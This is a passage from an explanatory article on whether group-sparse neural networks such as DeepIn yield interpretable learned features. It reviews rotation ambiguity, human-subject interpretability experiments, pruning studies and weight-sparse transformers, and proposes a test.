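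A network can predict accurately without learning even the right feature space. In a simulation with 15 input variables and three true features, an ordinary ReLU network with 50 hidden neurons predicted well once it had enough examples, but by this score it failed to recover the feature space at every sample size tested. Follain and Bach's method did recover it.

Follain and Bach's earlier paper, *Nonparametric Linear Feature Learning in Regression Through Regularisation* (2023), penalises the slopes of the whole prediction function instead of the weights. Two networks that make the same predictions therefore have the same penalty, however they represent their features. The penalty also stays the same when the input variables themselves are replaced with rotated combinations. Follain and Bach value this property because it means the penalty is "not biased towards specific directions". Variable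 selection is the special case in which the method must leave the inputs unrotated.

Treating all directions alike is reasonable for prediction when nobody knows which ones matter, but it makes the result harder to interpret. People have names for June rainfall or the activity of a gene, but few names for rotated mixtures of them, so a method that produces readable rows has to favour the original variables in some way.

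Every rotation preserves proportionality between columns, along with the zero columns and the number of independent features. If the column for gene A is twice the column for gene B, the prediction depends on the two genes only through 2A + B in every equivalent version of the matrix.

### How much is left to read

Suppose that a better penalty did settle the rotation. Someone would still have to read the matrix. Using the average numbers of features and variables that Tan and colleagues report, its size before and after training was roughly as follows:

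| Data set | Learned features kept | Input variables kept | Weights in B: before → after | Nonzero weights in g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlogFeedback | 11 | 31 | 78,400 → 340 | 26% |
| Alzheimer's (ADNI) | 138 | 139 | 36,864 → 19,000 | 90% |
| MNIST | 332 | 457 | 614,656 → 152,000 | 41% |
| FashionMNIST | 461 | 716 | 614,656 → 330,000 | 68% |

Reading B is practical only for BlogFeedback. At five seconds per weight, it would take about half an hour, compared with 26 hours for the Alzheimer's data and about 460 hours for FashionMNIST. Tan and colleagues discuss individual genes from the Alzheimer's analysis and illustrate their image results with maps of influential pixels, but they don't say what any particular row means in either case.

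On BlogFeedback, their significance test detected an effect of every learned feature in nearly all of 100 repetitions. This is good evidence that the network needs all of its features. It does not favour one version of the rows over another, because removing either u from the rainfall model or s from the rotated one would damage that model's predictions.

After reading B, an analyst would still have to understand the network g, which kept 90% of its weights on the Alzheimer's data. Analysts usually examine such a function by varying one learned feature, holding the others fixed and plotting the prediction. The resulting curve depends on the rotation. In the rainfall model, plotting the prediction against u gives a parabola whatever the fixed value of v. In the equivalent model, plotting it against s gives a flat line when t is 0 and a rising straight line when t is 1. An analyst who saw only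 the flat line would conclude that s has no effect.

Plotting two features at a time would reveal that interaction, but the number of plots grows quickly. Eleven features form 55 pairs, and 138 features form 9,453. Even plotting every pair could miss effects that depend on three or more features together.

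## Testing whether people understand the result better

It takes an experiment with people to show that a learned feature means something to them, because counting the zeros in B cannot show this. The papers on group-sparse networks present pictures rather than such experiments, so most of the evidence comes from studies of other kinds of sparsity.

### Pixel maps

Scardapane and colleagues drew maps showing the total strength of each pixel's outgoing weights. On 8-by-8 images of digits, the network ignored the strips at the far left and right, which the digits seldom reach. On MNIST, it ignored a white margin on all four sides. The maps are a useful check that the penalty removes the right pixels, but they show little about how the network recognises a digit. A pixel that is blank in every training image has no effect on the loss, so any penalty will shrink its weights. Even with ordinary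 weight decay, the MNIST network dropped 108 of the 784 pixels.

Tan and colleagues also looked for the pixels that distinguish one class from another. They trained DeepIn on only the 5s and 6s from MNIST and marked the pixels that mattered for predicting each digit. For a 5, these were mainly in the head at the upper right, the neck and the horizontal stroke at the bottom, areas that Tan and colleagues describe as blank in a 6. For a 6, the pixels were in the lower left, where the loop joins, and along the curve on the right. In a second test, the network identified T-shirts by their sleeves and collars and sneakers by their heels.

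These patterns are easy to recognise, but with only two classes, almost any method is likely to produce recognisable patterns. Even without a network, subtracting the average image of a 6 from the average image of a 5 should show the largest differences where one digit has ink and the other does not. A map from an unconstrained network might look just as sensible, but the paper does not include one for comparison. The only judges were the researchers, who knew which two classes the network was separating.

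The maps also do not show what any single learned feature, or row of B, does. Each column of B is either zero or nonzero for the whole network, so the selected pixels are the same for a 5 as for a 6. Two different maps must therefore depend on more than which columns are zero. On the full ten-class tasks, a map of the pixels DeepIn selected would cover more than half the image for MNIST and nearly all of it for FashionMNIST.

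### Two inputs or eight

A better test gives people a task with a right answer and changes only what they see of the model. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) registered their hypotheses in advance and ran four such experiments with 3,800 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with help from a linear regression.

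The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups. Two groups had a model with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and two had a model with eight. Within each pair, one group saw the model's coefficients and the other saw only its predictions. The fifth group had no model. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment. The researchers chose ten ordinary apartments for which the two models gave the same prediction, to the nearest $100,000, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the model was presented. For each apartment, participants with a model guessed what it would predict, saw the prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

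People who could see the small model's two coefficients were the best at guessing its predictions. In a pilot for a later experiment, people who saw the coefficients began to give estimates close to the model's before seeing its prediction, presumably because they had learned to apply the coefficients themselves.

Being able to simulate the model did not help people use it better. The model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have done best to follow it. Those who saw the two coefficients strayed about as far from its predictions as those with the hidden eight-input model. They reported a quarter of a point more confidence in the model on a five-point scale, but this difference was not significant in the second experiment. That experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and prices typical of the whole United States.

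Of the four displays, the one with eight visible coefficients left people worst at guessing the model's predictions and furthest off in their own price estimates. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but the pattern appeared in both experiments. Even DeepIn's smallest model on real data has about 340 weights in B. If people struggle with eight coefficients, reducing a group-sparse network to 340 weights may still leave far too many to help them understand it.

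The last apartments in each experiment tested whether people could catch a mistake. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms. Both models added $350,000 for each bathroom, so they priced it far too high. In the first two experiments, people who could see the coefficients corrected this price less than people who could not. The difference disappeared in the third experiment, in which 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model.

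Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients drew attention away from the apartment. Their fourth experiment had 800 participants and used only the two-input model. They warned some participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, corrections were again smaller among people who saw the coefficients than among those who didn't, but with it the two groups did not differ significantly.

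These experiments varied the number of inputs to a linear model, so they are most relevant to the column penalty. They also point to a risk of variable selection. The two-input model ignored the number of bedrooms, but participants could still see it, and it made the apartment look odd. A laboratory that stops measuring the variables with zero columns may lose the information it needs to notice an odd case.

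### Picking the more accurate model

People can also use explanations to choose between models. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) asked 796 people on Mechanical Turk to compare ten pairs of models that predicted Airbnb rental prices. The researchers had trained one model in each pair on listings from New York and the other on listings from Los Angeles, and tested both on New York listings. The right answer was the New York model, which was more accurate there.

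Participants saw a bar chart of the most important inputs for each model, with anywhere from one to 19 bars. For some participants the bars came from a ridge regression, which uses a squared penalty, and for others from a lasso regression. A third group saw attributions from SHAP, which divides a trained model's prediction among its inputs, and a fourth saw random numbers as a placebo. These were the percentages of correct choices:

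| Source of the bars | 19 numeric inputs | Eight more inputs, mostly categories | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% | 54.8% |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% | 50.9% |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% | 61.6% |

Participants would score 50% by guessing. With the placebo, they scored 60.2% on the larger set of inputs, although its bars contained no information. Dinu and colleagues suggest that participants chose the model with the smaller error on the example in front of them, which gives the right answer for six of the ten examples in that version. The lasso, the only sparse model among the four sources, did no better overall than random numbers.

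After allowing for differences between people and between examples, they found no evidence that the number of bars mattered. The estimated effect on the log-odds of a correct answer was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.06. If the figure applies to each added bar, as is usual, that interval is wider than it looks, because going from one bar to 19 could move someone with a 50% chance of answering correctly to anywhere between 37% and 75%. People could also barely do the task, so any display had little room to make a difference.

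The experiment varied how many inputs the chart displayed, not how many the model used. It therefore tests the effect of shortening an explanation, and provides only indirect evidence about a network with some of its columns removed.

### Guessing from learned features

For learned features, the most relevant experiment on people comes from Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*. They started with a ResNet-50 image classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The classifier's last layer scores each class with a weighted sum of 2,048 learned features. They refitted only this layer, using an *elastic net*, which combines the lasso with a squared penalty. The new layer used 20 to 30 features per class, and accuracy fell from 74.0% to 72.2%.

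Mechanical Turk workers saw five of the features that a layer used for a class, each shown as a computer-generated picture that strongly activates it, along with its weight. Without knowing the class, the workers chose which of three photographs matched it best. The right answer was the photograph that the network rated most likely to belong to that class. Across 1,000 tasks, workers were right 63.0% of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the original one. Guessing would give 33.3%.

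Of the experiments described here, this one shows people gaining the most from sparsity. But both layers used the same 2,048 features, so the penalty cannot have made any single feature easier to understand. Instead, it changed which features each class relied on, so that a short list of them captures more of the decision. In a version of the network trained to withstand small deliberate distortions, the sparse layer was 45.8% accurate when limited to the ten features with the largest weights for each class, compared with 29.0% for the original layer.

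The choice of network may also have helped. Wong and colleagues took the pictures in their main results from the distortion-resistant version, because pictures from ordinary networks are often hard to make out.

In the model g(Bx), the elastic net on the last layer corresponds to an entrywise penalty on the weights in g that multiply Bx. Unlike a row penalty, it lets each class drop a different set of features, so all 2,048 may remain in use. Some of the benefit might still carry over to a row penalty when only a few rows survive, since displaying five of 11 learned features would cover much of the model. Displaying five of the 332 rows that DeepIn kept on MNIST would not. ResNet-50's features also come after a nonlinear function, so the network cannot freely replace them with rotated mixtures as it can the rows of B.

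Wong and colleagues also used sparse layers to look for faults. One of their networks filtered abusive comments, and its developers had retrained it to stop treating words for religions and nationalities as signs of abuse. When the researchers gave the retrained network a sparse last layer, they noticed that such words made up 43% of the words displayed for features that counted as evidence against abuse. They tested this by adding the word "christianity" to the end of abusive comments that the filter had caught. The sparse version then classified 74.4% of them as harmless, and the original dense version 62.2%. Reading the sparse layer had thus led to a testable prediction that also held for the dense network.

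This seems to conflict with the apartment experiments, where seeing inside the model made mistakes harder to catch, but the tasks were different. The apartment buyers had to notice one strange case while also reading coefficients. The researchers studying the comment filter had no particular case to decide and were looking for a pattern in how the filter handled many comments. Sparsity may therefore be more useful for auditing a model than for making decisions with its help.

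### Pruning and recognisable concepts

Experiments on people are slow, so researchers often use automatic scores instead. In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) counted the units in ResNet-50 that respond to a concept people recognise, such as a colour, texture, object or scene. They used images in which people had labelled the pixels belonging to each concept. A unit counted as interpretable if the area where it was most active overlapped with the labelled area by more than 5% of the total area the two covered. This standard is lenient, since two areas of 100 pixels each would pass with only ten pixels in common.

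They then *pruned* the network, repeatedly deleting 20% of the remaining weights and retraining. Of the 2,048 units in the last group of layers, the number that were interpretable stayed level until about 17% of the weights were left, then declined along with accuracy. The result was similar in three networks with different starting weights.

Tan and colleagues argue that deep networks are hard to understand largely because they have surplus parameters. If surplus weights were hiding recognisable concepts, deleting more than four fifths of the weights should have increased the number of such concepts counted. Pruning did little harm, but it did not increase that number, at least by this measure.

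Frankle and Bau deleted single weights and kept every unit, so they did not test removing whole learned features. They point out that deleting whole units could have a different effect. The smaller network might have too little room to represent separate concepts. Or the deleted units might have been unnecessary, in which case the same number of recognisable units would make up a larger share of those left.

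In a later study, *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025) found damage at much lower levels of pruning. They pruned up to 70% of the weights in ResNet-18, a smaller classifier, trained on ten classes of photographs. Removing 10% or 20% made its *saliency maps*, which mark the pixels that most influence a prediction, more concentrated. To look for concepts, they used a program that groups image patches by how they activate the network. For parachutes, the main groups in the original network showed bright canopies against the sky. From 30% pruning onward, the groups increasingly mixed parachutes with unrelated textures, water and folds of cloth.

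This did not show in the accuracy, which was 84.2% before pruning, 85.6% at 30% pruning and 84.0% at 70%. The evidence about concepts is thin because the researchers judged the groups by eye and for only one class. Their conclusion describes the pruning as structured, which would mean removing whole units, but the procedure removed individual weights.

Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, scored saliency maps by how much of the marked area fell inside the outline of the object. They report "sweet spots" for ResNet-18 with 15% of its weights removed and ResNet-50 with 25.8% removed, where both accuracy and these scores improved. One of the two transformers they tested had no such point, and the other had only a partial one, where one of the scores got worse. A network also scores higher when it uses the part of the picture that people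 expect. One that recognises boats partly by the water around them would score badly, even if its saliency map were accurate and easy to understand.

The three studies used different networks and measures, which may explain why the concepts persisted up to 83% pruning in one and blurred at 30% in another. They give some reason to expect that mild sparsity is harmless, but all three removed single weights, so they provide no direct evidence about deleting rows or columns.

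### Networks with very few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI pushed sparsity much further in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small language models on Python code, keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They set 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a piece of quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do it, which they call a *circuit*. At equal prediction loss, the circuits in a sparse model had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense one.

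Gao and colleagues call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability, so they also examined three circuits by hand. They chose circuits that looked simple, and each took one researcher about a day. The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later part of the model uses the first neuron to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text.

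A second circuit determines how many brackets should close a list, which depends on whether the list is inside another list. It estimates the depth by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute this average and cause errors. When they tested long nested lists, the model closed them incorrectly, and so did dense models of similar ability. Predicting this error from the circuit before seeing it is better evidence of understanding than a plausible description would be.

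Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability. Among models of the same size, those with more weights set to zero had smaller circuits but made worse predictions.

These models have entrywise sparsity, which leaves each neuron with only a few connections. Row and column penalties do not produce that, so the results support adding an entrywise penalty on B more than they support DeepIn's two group penalties. The results also give a reason for caution about removing rows, since a row penalty makes the representation narrower. When Gao and colleagues made their models wider but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, both the predictions and the circuits improved.

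### Descriptions that fail on new text

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether single weights in such models have a role that can be described. They set one weight to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a separate language model write up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters. One rule was that the current word is "import" or "from".

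To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied. This had to undo at least 75% of the damage to the predictions, and restoring the weight everywhere else could undo no more than 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of the text, since a rule that always applies would undo all the damage without explaining anything. These were the shares of nonzero weights with a rule that passed:

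| Model | On the text used to write the rule | On one new text | Reliably, over ten new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models are the cleanest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. The sparse model's rate was 1.6 times the dense model's on the text used to write the rules, and more than six times the dense model's under the strictest test. Most of the dense model's rules had fitted coincidences in the text used to write them. Similarly, if a researcher names a row of B by looking at the images that activate it most strongly, the name could fit coincidences in those images.

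Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable rule. Some of these weights may have a role that a short rule about neighbouring words cannot express. The rules that passed describe when a weight matters, but not what it does. A language model wrote the rules and a computer scored them, so the experiment did not check whether people could use them. Changing the language model shifted the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points, although the ranking of the four models stayed the same.

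### A test for the rows of B

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, notes recent calls for interpretability claims that are reproducible and falsifiable. The claim that DeepIn's learned features are meaningful could meet that standard if researchers tested it with methods from the experiments above.

The apartment experiments worked because the models made the same predictions and differed only in presentation. Rotation makes a similar comparison easy for B. Researchers could show one group the rows that training produced and another group a random rotation of those rows, with g adjusted to keep every prediction the same. If the row penalty finds meaningful features, the first group should do better.

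The task could have two stages. First, one group of people would look at examples with high and low values of a learned feature and write a short description of the feature. A second group would then see only the description and two new examples, and pick the example with the higher value. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Using new examples and new readers would guard against descriptions that fit only the examples they were based on.

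A second comparison would use the first-layer neurons of an unconstrained network with similar accuracy. This is needed to test whether the penalties made the features easier to understand, because the rotated rows can show only whether training produced a readable version of B. Readers should see the same number of randomly chosen features from each network, so that the researchers cannot pick the clearest ones.

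Such a study would be affordable. If people are right about half the time, detecting a difference of five percentage points with 80% probability takes about 1,600 independent answers per group. The study would need more answers if each person answered many questions, because answers from the same person tend to be alike. The BlogFeedback model would be a practical one to test first, since it has only 11 learned features to describe.
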